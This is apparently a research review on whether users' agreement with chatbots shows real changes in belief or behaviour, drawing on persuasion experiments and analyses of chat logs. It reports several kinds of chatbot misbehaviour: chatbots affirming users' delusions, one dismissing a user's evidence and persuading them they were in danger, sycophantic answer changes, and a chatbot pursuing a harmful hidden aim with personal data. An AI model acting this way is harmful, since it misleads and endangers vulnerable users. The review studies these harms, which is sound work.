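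Outside researchers cannot always compare what users said in a conversation with the beliefs measured outside it. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues collected nearly 19,000 conversations, but the public can read only 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow the researchers to share the rest, because the conversations often contain personal data and because conversations labelled with their effects could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

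## Whether people who agree then act differently

Signing a petition under one's own name, giving away money or dropping a habit takes at least a little sacrifice, unlike giving a belief rating or writing "you're right", so what people do after a conversation might show more clearly whether they meant what they said in it. Several experiments have measured behaviour after a conversation with a chatbot, but few compare people who expressed agreement with people who didn't. The one that comes closest found no detectable difference in what they did next.

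### Remorse on Reddit

That experiment took place on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities with their own volunteer moderators. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, worked with seven communities ranging from 464,000 to 37 million members. They wrote to 7,393 people who had recently posted a comment that was removed in moderation and that an automated classifier rated as toxic. Toxic here means roughly that the comment was rude or threatening enough to drive others away. About 12% (893 people) agreed to take part without payment. The chatbot sent an opening question to 553 of them, and the other 340 formed a control group that never heard from it.

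In the first round, from August to December 2023, the chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked why the person had written it. Many people became defensive or found the chatbot condescending. In the second round, which ran until April 2024, the chatbot asked either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the person had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

The researchers read 150 conversations closely, then labelled every conversation in which the person had answered. In about 21% of these, people reflected on their own behaviour, and about the same share contained hostility. One person called the chat cathartic and promised to "spread less toxicity online". Another attributed their outbursts to loneliness and to being rejected by strangers when they asked for help. Reflection rose from 12% of conversations in the first round to 34% in the second, while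 hostility fell from 29% to 11%. The second round's gentler questions probably explain much of this change. But a smaller share of the people invited responded in that round (9%, down from 20%), and those who did may already have been more willing to reflect.

Foote and colleagues then compared participants' public comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. The table gives the estimated effect of being offered a conversation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

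| Outcome | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of comments (standard deviations) | −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.15) | +0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Share of comments that were toxic (standard deviations) | −0.04 (−0.28 to 0.19) | +0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Chance of having another comment removed (percentage points) | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | +0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) |
| Chance of suspension from Reddit (percentage points) | not measured | −0.8 (−6.3 to 4.6) |

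None of these effects is statistically significant, and all are close to zero. The intervals make a large average improvement unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

The researchers also compared people who had reflected with people who had chatted without reflecting, a comparison that most persuasion experiments leave out. People who had reflected were 12.7 points more likely to have another comment removed in the first round (−4.8 to 30.2) and 1.8 points less likely in the second (−19.2 to 15.7). Their comments did not become detectably less toxic than other people's in either round.

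This is a looser test of expressed agreement than it appears, because the label "reflective" covered both people who promised to do better and people who described their own toxicity and didn't mind it, including one who enjoyed venting "from the safety of a keyboard". Even if the few who made promises had kept them, averaging them with the others under that label could have hidden the improvement.

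### Why remorse might not change behaviour

Some participants may not have meant what they wrote. The invitation came through the channel moderators use to contact members and mentioned a research study, so people who had just lost a comment had some reason to look contrite. But nobody paid them to stay, they could leave at any point, and many insulted the chatbot. Several of the reflective replies were also longer and more personal than courtesy required.

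Others may have meant what they said but failed to act on it. Many told the chatbot that they already knew their behaviour was wrong. If so, they held that opinion when they posted the comment, and the conversation had no belief to change. People often write such comments in anger, when their opinions about good manners may have little influence on them. Similarly, how much counselling clients speak in favour of changing during a session barely predicts what they do afterwards.

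A third explanation, which Foote and colleagues find compelling, is that the people who had good conversations seldom posted toxic comments anyway and so had little room to improve. Their evidence supports this only in part. People with a more toxic record were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, but their record and community together explained less than 5% of the variation in hostility. People with a cleaner record were not clearly more likely to reflect (p = .12). Roughly 60% to 70% of the control group had another comment removed for any reason within the month, so many participants had room to improve on that measure.

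The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. In the second round, only about a quarter of the people assigned to a chatbot reflected on their behaviour. If reflecting had lowered their chance of another removal by 30 percentage points and nobody else had changed, the average for the whole group would have fallen by about 7.6 points, which is still inside the confidence interval. The direct comparison between people who reflected and people who didn't is more sensitive. It makes a gap of 30 points unlikely in either round, but it could easily have missed a gap of 10. That comparison also isn't randomised, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

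The data cannot separate these explanations. They show only that remorse in these chats was not associated with a large improvement in behaviour. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. A current model might well hold a better conversation, which could lead more people to change their behaviour or just to say that they will.

### Promised donations

The Reddit results may reflect how hard it is to break a toxic habit more than whether people were sincere. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) studied an easier action, giving away a few pence. It paired up online workers for 1,017 typed conversations, in which one person tried to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Afterwards, both people privately entered the amount they wanted to give.

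Coders reviewed 300 of the conversations and found 236 in which the listener had agreed to donate. Of these listeners, 88 (37%) gave nothing, 22 (9%) gave less than they had promised, and seven gave more. The paper's own percentages for the first two groups are 43% and 11%, which would fit a total of about 205 people instead of 236. Either way, roughly four in ten people who promised a donation broke the promise completely within minutes.

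Such a short gap leaves little time for forgetting or second thoughts, so many of these people probably never intended to pay, or agreed because it is unpleasant to refuse someone asking for money for children. That would fit Kelman's account of compliance, since they typed the final amount in private. But the persuaders were human, and people may feel less need to save face in front of a chatbot, so a smaller share of the promises made to chatbots could be empty.

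Listeners often broke their promises to donate, but a promise could still help predict donations if people who made none rarely gave. Across all 1,017 conversations, 54% of listeners donated something. Among those who had promised, 57% to 63% did, depending on which total is right. Because most listeners promised, this small gap understates the difference between those who promised and those who didn't. Measuring that difference would require the donation rate among listeners who didn't promise.

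Wang and colleagues also tested whether personality predicted who kept their word. More agreeable people seemed somewhat more likely to do so, but the result was not statistically significant. If the pattern holds up, it would be evidence against the idea that agreement means least when it comes from agreeable people.

### Petitions and attitudes

Chatbots can get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with a chatbot that tried to get them to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A control group talked with a chatbot about a non-political topic. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The chatbot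 raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study it also raised donations to the organisation by about 8p.

The researchers also measured support for the petition before and after the conversation. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not also produce the most signatures. The correlation between attitude change and signatures was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across the eight in the second. These figures are very imprecise because there were so few versions. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of about −0.5 to 0.55 for the first study and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a strong relationship remains possible in the second.

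There is better evidence that larger changes in attitude did not go along with more signatures. In the second study, a chatbot that supplied facts about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signing. Across versions of the chatbot, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.87 and 0.85) but was unrelated to signing.

Even a precise correlation of zero across versions would say little about individuals. Take two invented chatbots, each of which talks with 100 people:

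| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| People who changed their minds | 40 | 20 |
| of whom signed | 24 (60%) | 14 (70%) |
| People who did not change their minds | 60 | 80 |
| of whom signed | 6 (10%) | 16 (20%) |
| Total who signed | 30 | 30 |

People who change their minds after talking to chatbot A or chatbot B can be far more likely to sign a petition, even if A changes twice as many minds as B and gets no more signatures. Comparing only the two chatbots' totals would then suggest that attitudes and signing are unrelated. Kelman's comic-book experiment showed a similar difference between results for individuals and results for groups. The correlations in the petition experiments are therefore a reason not to assume that the chatbot that changes more minds will get more signatures, but they leave open whether a particular user who says "you've convinced me" will sign.

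In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among people who had. Many of the extra signatures therefore probably came from people who already agreed with the petition, and the chatbot gave them an opportunity and a push to sign. A user might express agreement throughout such a conversation and then act on it without having changed their mind.

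The procedure also tested whether people did what they said they would. After the conversation, participants said whether they wished to sign, and those who said yes could go on to the petition page and complete the form, or abandon it. The main results count only completed signatures. The number who said yes but did not complete the form would be a chatbot counterpart to the broken promises in the donation study, recorded minutes after the conversation and away from the chatbot.

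### Building up small agreements

In the second petition study, the researchers designed one strategy, commitment escalation, to get people to express agreement. The chatbot first sought agreement on a shared value, then a stated intention and finally an explicit pledge, so that signing would feel consistent with what the person had already said. A person might agree that children should not grow up poor, then that the government should act, and then that they would add their name.

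Building up agreements raised signing by 20.6 points, so it seems to work, but hardly better than the average of the eight strategies (19.7). It was more effective than giving facts about the issue (16.2), and a little less effective than helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) or letting the chatbot combine all the strategies (23.7). Because every version of the chatbot was trying to get a signature, the comparison does not show how much the pledges themselves contributed.

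The strategy makes transcripts harder to interpret. Almost anybody would give the first agreements in the sequence, and they concede nothing. Counting them would make the chatbot seem exceptionally convincing when it had only asked more often for a yes. The pledge at the end is better evidence of what the person will do next, though it may have come from a wish to be consistent. People who state a view sometimes come to believe it later, so a pledge made for consistency could lead to conviction, but a signature collected a minute afterwards wouldn't show whether it had.

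### Actions after weeks and months

Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert human persuaders included a donation experiment with 2,888 people. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, without being told which, or had a non-political conversation as a control. Each then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked with the AI gave about 21p more, and people who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more.

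About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated. Belief ratings also fade over months, but part of the AI's effect on political attitudes was still measurable in the same follow-up. The conversation may have created a momentary willingness to give. It may instead have lastingly changed people's opinion of Save the Children, but too weakly to affect a second donation, or in a way they felt they had already acted on.

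In a UK AI Security Institute trial, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions.

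Straight after the conversation, participants had rated how much they intended to follow the advice. This rating was a stronger predictor of whether they later reported following it than their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was. This is some evidence for taking stated intentions seriously, at least when people state them in a survey. A combined measure of the number of messages, questions and objections in the chat had no clear relationship with following the advice. But the measure mixed pushback with ordinary curiosity, so it is weak evidence about objections alone.

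The main weakness is that nobody observed the behaviour. Luettgau and colleagues note that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer that made them look good. Someone who told the researchers they would take up running, and who dislikes seeming inconsistent, has a reason to report a run. The same habit of giving agreeable answers could then produce both the stated intention and the reported action, making the two appear linked. In the control group, 59.5% reported following the chatbot's suggestions, which suggests that people readily report doing so, although advice about a hobby is also easy and pleasant to follow.

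People can also follow advice they doubt. Someone with back pain who thinks a chatbot's recommended stretches probably won't help may still try them because they are free and might work.

### Behaviour as a test of belief

Behaviour is also imperfect evidence of belief, although researchers often treat it as the final proof that persuasion worked. It is enough when the goal is to change what people do. A charity wants donations, and the moderators of a Reddit community want fewer insults, whatever the members privately think.

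People can act without having changed a belief. They may have already held the belief, like many of the petition signers, or they may give in to pressure, try something out, or act for another reason. If the mother in the sugar example serves cake at the next party, she may have accepted the chatbot's account of the trials, or she may be serving it because her sister brought it.

People also change a belief without acting. Sometimes habit or anger gets in the way, as it may have for the remorseful Reddit users. Sometimes the change is too small to matter for the decision. Suppose that the mother keeps sugar off the table whenever

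p × H > C

where p is her confidence that sugar makes children hyperactive, H is how much she would mind the chaos, and C is how much she minds disappointing the children. If H is five times C, she will ban sugar as long as she is more than 20% confident. A conversation that takes her from 90% to 30% changes her mind substantially and leaves the party exactly as it was. One that takes her from 25% to 15% puts the cake back on the table. An experiment that recorded only what she served would miss the first change and make too much of the second. And if she also bans sugar to protect the children's teeth, no change in her belief about hyperactivity need ever show.

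An action is better evidence of belief when the person would have little reason to do it without holding that belief, and when neither the chatbot nor a researcher seems to expect it. Few of the actions in these experiments meet both conditions, but a bet would come closer. Some weeks after the conversation, researchers could give the mother £5 to stake on whether a new trial will find that sugar affects children's behaviour, without mentioning the chatbot. She could lose money by betting on a claim she had agreed with only out of politeness, and her concern about teeth, which is also a reason to ban sugar, would not affect the bet. She might still bet on what she thinks scientists will find instead of what she has seen at parties, and acquiescence persisted in surveys that paid people for correct answers, so the bet would need a control group.

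## What logs of real chatbot use show

Outside experiments, hardly anyone asks chatbot users to rate a belief or bet on it, so researchers studying ordinary use have to rely on what people typed. Logs cover millions of conversations, but most users do not say what they believe. A very small number say they now believe something false, and it is hard to check whether the conversation changed their minds.

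### How users answer a contradiction

The main comparison in Huang's WildChat study covers 855 replies to a clear challenge and 922 replies to an endorsement. A language model sorted the replies by type. None of them came in the middle of an existing argument.

| User's reply | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Says the chatbot misread the request | 5.7% | 2.8% |
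| Acknowledgement | 2.1% | 5.5% |

Between 6% and 10% of users changed the subject. In the remaining replies to a challenge, more than 60% of the total, people presumably carried on with their task or asked something else. Huang gives no separate figure for concessions.

Acknowledgements were more than twice as common after the chatbot agreed with the user as after it contradicted them. Chatbots probably also endorse what users say far more often than they clearly challenge it. Most acknowledgements in a log therefore likely come from people who have just heard their own opinion confirmed and had no reason to change their minds. Counting acknowledgements as signs of persuasion would probably overstate how often users are persuaded.

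The 20.5% applies only to plain contradictions, because Huang picked out the clearest ones. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of users pushed back, although with so few conversations the true figure could be from about 2% to 22%. Users may push back less often against a mild "some researchers would disagree" than against a flat "that is wrong".

There is only weak evidence that users push back mainly when the chatbot is mistaken, so letting a challenge pass does not reliably suggest that they recognised a good correction. Users pushed back against 19.3% of the challenges that a language model judged correct and 23.8% of those it judged incorrect. When a different model judged a smaller set, the gap was wider, and the rates were 13.8% and 26.6%, respectively. The two models agreed only moderately about which challenges were correct, so the size of the gap remains uncertain.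 In both sets, roughly three-quarters of the users who answered a challenge judged incorrect did not dispute it.

### What silence means

A user who does not push back is only slightly more likely to have been persuaded than users in general. Suppose a chatbot challenges 1,000 people and persuades 100, none of whom push back. If 205 of the others object, as in Huang's sample, the 100 persuaded users make up 12.6% of the 795 who do not object, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

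Some of the 795 may have objected without the language model detecting it. On a public test set of conversations about recommendations, the model found only about 45% of the disagreements that people had marked, although about 86% of the ones it reported were correct. If it performed similarly on WildChat, the true rate of pushback after a challenge would be closer to 40% than 20%. Even then, only about 16% of the users who didn't push back would have been persuaded.

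Another check used human labels from a 2025 study of user feedback by Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi. Of the replies that Huang's model classified as pushback, 88% had a label for negative feedback. This supports the idea that the model rarely mislabels other replies as pushback, but the check is only partial because a user can complain that an answer is too long without disputing anything in it.

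Slightly more users leave without replying after a challenge, and their silence is even harder to interpret. In a random subset of 300 conversations, Huang counted users who left as not pushing back and found a pushback rate of 14.0% after a challenge and 6.7% after an endorsement.

Users often don't complain when a chatbot fails them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to search 100,000 English WildChat conversations for failures, such as wrong answers or answers that missed what the user wanted. It found failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In another 12%, the user's messages showed the failure, and the rest were mixed.

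The 79% is partly due to how short the conversations are. In 63% of them, the user wrote only one message and so could not complain later. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations in which the user wrote more than once, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 50%. The chatbots were versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Newer models failed much less often when given a sample of the same opening messages, but most of their failures would still have been invisible in a log.

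A user who leaves without replying to a false answer may have believed it or seen through it. In the most common type of invisible failure, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the user leaves abruptly and without explanation. In another, the confidence trap, the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. When a conversation has only one user message, nothing the user wrote can show whether they believed the answer.

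### Pushback when people ask for advice

People sometimes argue with a chatbot about their own lives, which they know better than it does. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which somebody asked what they should do. Users pushed back in 21% of the conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% across other subjects, including health, careers and money.

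These percentages look similar to Huang's but measure something different. Anthropic's researchers counted conversations that contained any pushback, and users have many chances to push back in a long conversation. Huang looked at a single reply to a clear challenge. Some conversations about health or money may have contained nothing to object to, so a lower rate there does not mean users found Claude more convincing on those subjects.

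Pushback can also change what the chatbot says. Claude was sycophantic, agreeing with or praising the user excessively, in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. In one example Anthropic describes, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy, and an older version of Claude changed its answer after the user objected.

A user who writes "exactly" may be agreeing with their own original opinion, as in Jiang and colleagues' debates. Researchers therefore need to record what the user is agreeing with and whether it matches the user's starting position. Anthropic's researchers did not try to infer belief change from these conversations, and wrote that they could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

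### Searching for people who adopted false beliefs

Sharma and colleagues did try to identify changed beliefs in their study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, but only false ones. They wanted to know how often the chatbot left people with a distorted view of reality. The conversations came from a single week in December 2025 and went through three steps:

1. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. About 110,000 remained.
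2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This rating depended mostly on what the chatbot did. Confirming that the user was the target of a government plot would count as severe.
3. Where the potential for harm was moderate or severe, Opus looked for evidence that the user had actually adopted or deepened a false belief.

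It found such evidence in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 (one in 2,100). Sharma and colleagues illustrate scale with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the same rate, that chatbot would have about 48,000 such conversations a day.

The instructions for the third step set a fairly high bar. As described earlier, "good point" and "that makes sense" did not count. The belief had to be false or unfounded, and the user had to do something like one of the following:

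- report having already acted on the belief, for example by quitting a job
- say that the belief had deepened, in words that expressed real conviction
- say that they had changed their mind about a fact, and now be wrong about it
- say that false information from the chatbot had transformed their view of reality
- treat an interpretation as established fact after the chatbot endorsed it
- show delusional thinking and say that the chatbot's support had made them surer
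- regret having believed what the chatbot told them

The last of these could identify someone who no longer held the belief, so the list covers people who had adopted a false belief at some point, even if they had dropped it by the end of the conversation.

The 0.048% doesn't measure how often Claude corrected people's mistakes, because a true belief could never count toward it. If Claude had persuaded the mother in the earlier example that sugar does not make children hyperactive, the search would not have counted her even if she wrote "I was completely wrong". If Claude had instead told her that she was right, she would probably still not have been counted. The second step treats a failure to challenge a minor factual error as mild, and the third step examined only moderate and severe cases, so the search largely excluded everyday misconceptions.

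### How well the markers were checked

The validation was much stronger for the second step than for the third. A person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare with Opus's. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The scales covered the potential for harm and things that might increase it, such as a user's emotional attachment to the chatbot, but not evidence that a belief had changed.

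Clear cases of users adopting false beliefs were too rare for a similar test. Sharma and colleagues instead adjusted the model's instructions until its answers matched their own judgement on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when it searched the larger set of conversations that those examples came from.

That is somewhat reassuring, but a modest rate of false alarms could still account for much of the total. About 7,200 conversations had a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. If the 720 or so positive cases all came from this group, the model flagged one in ten. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the conversations in which no false belief had been adopted or deepened, nearly half of the 720 would be false alarms. Having people read a random sample of the positive cases would give a much better estimate,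 though privacy rules may make that difficult.

The models do not appear to have always followed their instructions. The instructions for another scale, which measured whether users treated Claude as an authority above them, explicitly excluded users who placed themselves above Claude. Yet such users were the second most common group among the conversations flagged as moderate or severe on that scale. In the search for adopted beliefs, a summary of about 50 positive cases lists "this makes so much sense" as a statement of belief, although the instructions gave almost the same phrase as an example of what not to count. Those users may also have said something stronger, and the quotations in the summaries are illustrative rather than exact, so this is a reason for caution but not proof of an error.

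### Whether the figure is a lower bound

Sharma and colleagues think their estimates probably understate how often people adopt distorted beliefs or act on them. They point to users who never return to the chat and to people who come to believe something false without realising that anything has gone wrong. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they would miss someone who heard a claim in one chat and said in a later one that they now believed it. In a test on 5,000 other conversations, their initial screening also discarded about 12% of those that the full analysis rated as having moderate or severe potential for harm.

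Role play could instead make the figure too high. A user who writes "I now see that I am the chosen one" may be speaking as a character in a story. The instructions exclude such lines, but a model given a single transcript can misclassify fiction as belief, especially if the user set up the game in an earlier conversation.

Beliefs that users already held are a more serious problem. The search deliberately included conversations in which a false belief had deepened, and greater confidence is a real change in belief. But one statement it counted was that the chatbot had confirmed what the user always suspected, which a user whose confidence had not changed could also say.

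Such cases may be common. In most of the conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, users actively sought confirmation and built on it, and the chatbot contributed mainly by agreeing with them. People who ask a chatbot to confirm that their neighbours are spying on them, for example, usually suspect it already. The chatbot rarely invented claims outright.

Whether the 0.048% is a lower bound therefore depends on what it is meant to measure. It underestimates how often users adopt or deepen a false belief if the share of affected users who say so in the chat is smaller than the share of positive cases that are correct. If half of the positive cases were correct, for example, it would be too low unless at least half of the affected users had said so. That seems unlikely, given how little most users say. Sharma and colleagues' conclusion is therefore plausible, though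 their validation does not establish it.

The figure is less reliable as a lower bound on how often Claude gave someone a false belief they did not already hold. Many of the 720 conversations might not count, because the study does not separate new beliefs from deepened ones. Separating them would require knowing what people believed when they opened the chat. A user's first message sometimes shows this, but rarely in enough detail to tell whether they were 60% or 95% sure.

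### Thumbs up

Users of Claude can also rate a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same analysis to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, moral judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The ratings also differed by the kind of apparent harm. They were above average for conversations in which users had apparently adopted or deepened a false belief, but well below average for those in which users had apparently acted against their own values or taken on moral judgements that were not really theirs.

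Sharma and colleagues suggest that people can acquire false beliefs without noticing, and so remain satisfied. That is plausible, but the difference in ratings is partly a result of how the categories were defined. Users could count as having adopted a false belief if they thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and people who write that are likely to click thumbs-up. To count as having acted against their values, users had to express regret or something similar, which makes a thumbs-down more likely.

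A thumbs-up is weak evidence of belief change. It goes to the company instead of the chatbot, so politeness towards the chatbot may influence it less than it influences a reply like "you're right". But users give it to a whole conversation, which they can like because it was kind, useful or flattering. They may be especially pleased when the chatbot agrees with them, which is when they have least reason to change their minds, so a chatbot could get more thumbs-up ratings than another while changing fewer beliefs. People who click may also differ from those who don't.

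### Delusional spirals

The clearest examples of belief in chat logs come from people who later said that chatbots had harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs supplied by 19 such people or their families. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so their sample can help describe such cases but not estimate how common they are.

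The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. More than 121,000 of the messages came from one person's logs. Moore and colleagues read parts of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots said, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. One code marked messages in which a user endorsed a delusion. The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. For most codes, they counted a score of 7 or more as a match.

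On average, 15.5% of a participant's messages endorsed a delusion. Around half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and around half discussed whether the AI was sentient. Others believed that they were being watched or had supernatural powers. About 65% of the chatbots' messages affirmed or encouraged the user, and more than a third described the user or the conversation as highly significant.

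The 15.5% is approximate. To test the coding, three of the researchers independently judged each of 560 messages. Among the 280 drawn at random, across all 28 codes, the model marked 49 as matches. At least two of the three judges agreed with only 19 of those, and they found six matches that the model had missed, so the model marked nearly twice as many matches as the people did. If that held for delusions too, the true share would be about 8%, but only 20 of the 560 messages tested that code, which is too few to tell.

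The exact percentage matters less here than in Sharma and colleagues' study because the participants repeated themselves so often. A model may misclassify one message in which a user claims to have discovered a new branch of mathematics, but it is less likely to be wrong about a user who returns to the claim for weeks and builds further theories on it. Repetition helps less if every message is ambiguous in the same way, as might happen in a long piece of fiction.

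Fiction and belief can also merge over time. One participant began by writing a screenplay with ChatGPT, grew attached to a character in it, had the chatbot play that character, and developed romantic feelings after it wrote love letters. Moore and colleagues also describe a participant who started by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. Excluding role play, as Sharma and colleagues did, could remove the early part of such a case, and perhaps the later part too.

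Early pushback does not prove that a user remained unconvinced. In another log, a user cited articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence that the AI was not sentient, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence. The user came to believe that the chatbot was being tormented, and it persuaded them that they were in danger because of what they had discovered.

### Evidence from outside the chat

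Moore and colleagues' study, unlike the other log studies described here, had some evidence of what participants believed outside their chatbot conversations. Participants reported psychological harm, and some said they had felt deluded. Journalists had investigated the events described in some of the logs, and their reporting supported those accounts. Separate interviews with many of the participants were also consistent with their logs. Some participants had spent weeks in a deluded state, which damaged their relationships and careers, and one took their own life. Politeness or a wish to end the conversation is therefore a very poor explanation for what they wrote.

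The evidence is less informative about how the beliefs began. Moore and colleagues had no formal diagnoses or records of the participants' mental health before or after the conversations. Most participants mentioned a mental health condition at some point in their chats, according to the model's coding, which makes it harder to tell what they might have come to believe without a chatbot. People may also misremember how their delusions began, particularly after joining a group of people who blame chatbots for theirs.

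The order of messages provides limited evidence that users and chatbots encourage each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also tended to continue for much longer after either side expressed romantic interest. These patterns could also arise because people who were already deeply attached both expressed more affection and kept talking for longer.

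### Following a person across conversations

Moore and colleagues could follow some participants for two years or more, whereas the other studies looked at single conversations. Long histories could also help show whether ordinary beliefs have changed, because people often return to a subject without thinking about what they said before. Suppose the mother writes "fair point, thanks" and comes back a month later to ask for party food that won't make the children hyperactive. Nobody has asked for her opinion about sugar, but her request takes the old belief for granted. The request would be better evidence of what she believes than her earlier "fair point".

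To find such cases systematically, researchers could look for users who stated a position, received a clear challenge and mentioned the same subject in a new conversation at least a few weeks later. They could then compare how these users replied to the challenge with what they took for granted in the later conversation. Users who were never challenged could serve as a rough comparison group, since people also change their minds for other reasons. If users who wrote "you're right" went back to their old belief as often as those who hadn't replied to the challenge, the phrase would be almost no evidence of belief change.

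This method would still miss many people. Those who return to a subject probably care about it more than those who don't, and someone who was fully persuaded may have no reason to bring it up again. Some chatbots remember earlier conversations, so a user might avoid restating an opinion that the chatbot had already disputed. Researchers can also rarely tell from a later message how confident the person is.

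Researchers can reach users who left only by contacting them outside the chat. Anthropic's researchers propose interviewing people who have received guidance from Claude to learn what they did with it. A company could also ask a random sample of users to rate one belief before a conversation, then send them the same question a week later on a page separate from the chatbot. The sample would need to include people who closed the window after one answer, because they account for much of ordinary use and leave almost nothing else to study. Many would ignore the follow-up, but the company could at least compare their first ratings and transcripts with those of the people who answered it.

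## How well belief change can be read from a transcript

Few companies will ever ask most of their users what they believe, so a measure that needed only transcripts would be very useful. It could be a human coder's judgement or a language model's estimate. In one direct test, language models predicted changes in people's belief ratings better than chance, but their errors were too large to show how any one person's belief had changed.

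### Predicting the second rating

Shen and colleagues ran this test on the 1,035 conversations described earlier, in which people rated a belief before and after getting everyday advice from GPT-4o. Each conversation lasted five to ten rounds and covered a question such as whether companies can be trusted with personal data. The researchers gave four language models the belief statement, the first rating and the whole conversation, and asked each model to predict the second rating.

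| Model | Correlation with actual change | Typical error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.1 |

The typical error here is the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. Predicting the average change for everyone, without reading the conversations, would have given a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. GPT-4o's typical error was 20. Its misses averaged 14.3 points, while predicting no change for anyone would have missed by about 15.7 on average, the average size of the changes.

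Suppose GPT-4o predicts that the mother in the sugar example will go from 80 to 60. If its errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of people with that prediction will end up below 40 or above 80. So she could have changed twice as much as predicted, or not at all.

Individual errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of conversations, but a model's bias remains. Llama's predictions were 2.8 points too high on average, while the average change in the study, with rises and falls offsetting each other, was only about three points.

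Giving the models each participant's age, job, personality scores and other details did not consistently improve their predictions. The chatbot's behaviour seemed to matter more. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate (a correlation of 0.54) when the chatbot had used personal information to pursue a harmful hidden aim. All four models did worst (0.18 to 0.34) when it had used that information for a benign one. Shen and colleagues suggest that belief change is easier to predict when the persuasion is more overt.

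All four models are now several generations old. Current models may do better, but even they can't detect a change of mind that left no trace in the conversation.

### What the first rating gives away

These correlations do not show how much the users' agreement revealed, because the models also received the first rating and the chatbot's messages. The first rating alone can predict a lot. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up, and regression to the mean will pull some very high and very low ratings back. If the first and second ratings are equally spread out, then:

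correlation between first rating and change = −(standard deviation of change) ÷ (2 × standard deviation of ratings)

The changes had a standard deviation of about 22. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25, an invented but plausible figure, the correlation between the first rating and the change would be −22 ÷ 50, or −0.44. A forecaster could then have matched most of the models without reading any conversations, by predicting only that high ratings would fall and low ones would rise. With a standard deviation of 30, the correlation would be −0.37. The models may not have used the first rating this way, but Shen and colleagues' conclusion that the conversations themselves carried a meaningful signal needs a further test.

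Researchers could run that test by giving a model progressively more information about the same people:

1. the first rating alone
2. the first rating and the chatbot's messages
3. both of these and the user's messages, with every expression of agreement removed
4. the full conversation

The improvement from the third version to the fourth would show how much expressed agreement adds. Removing pushback instead would show whether objections are more informative than agreement, as they were in tutoring and counselling. Shen and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could make this comparison.

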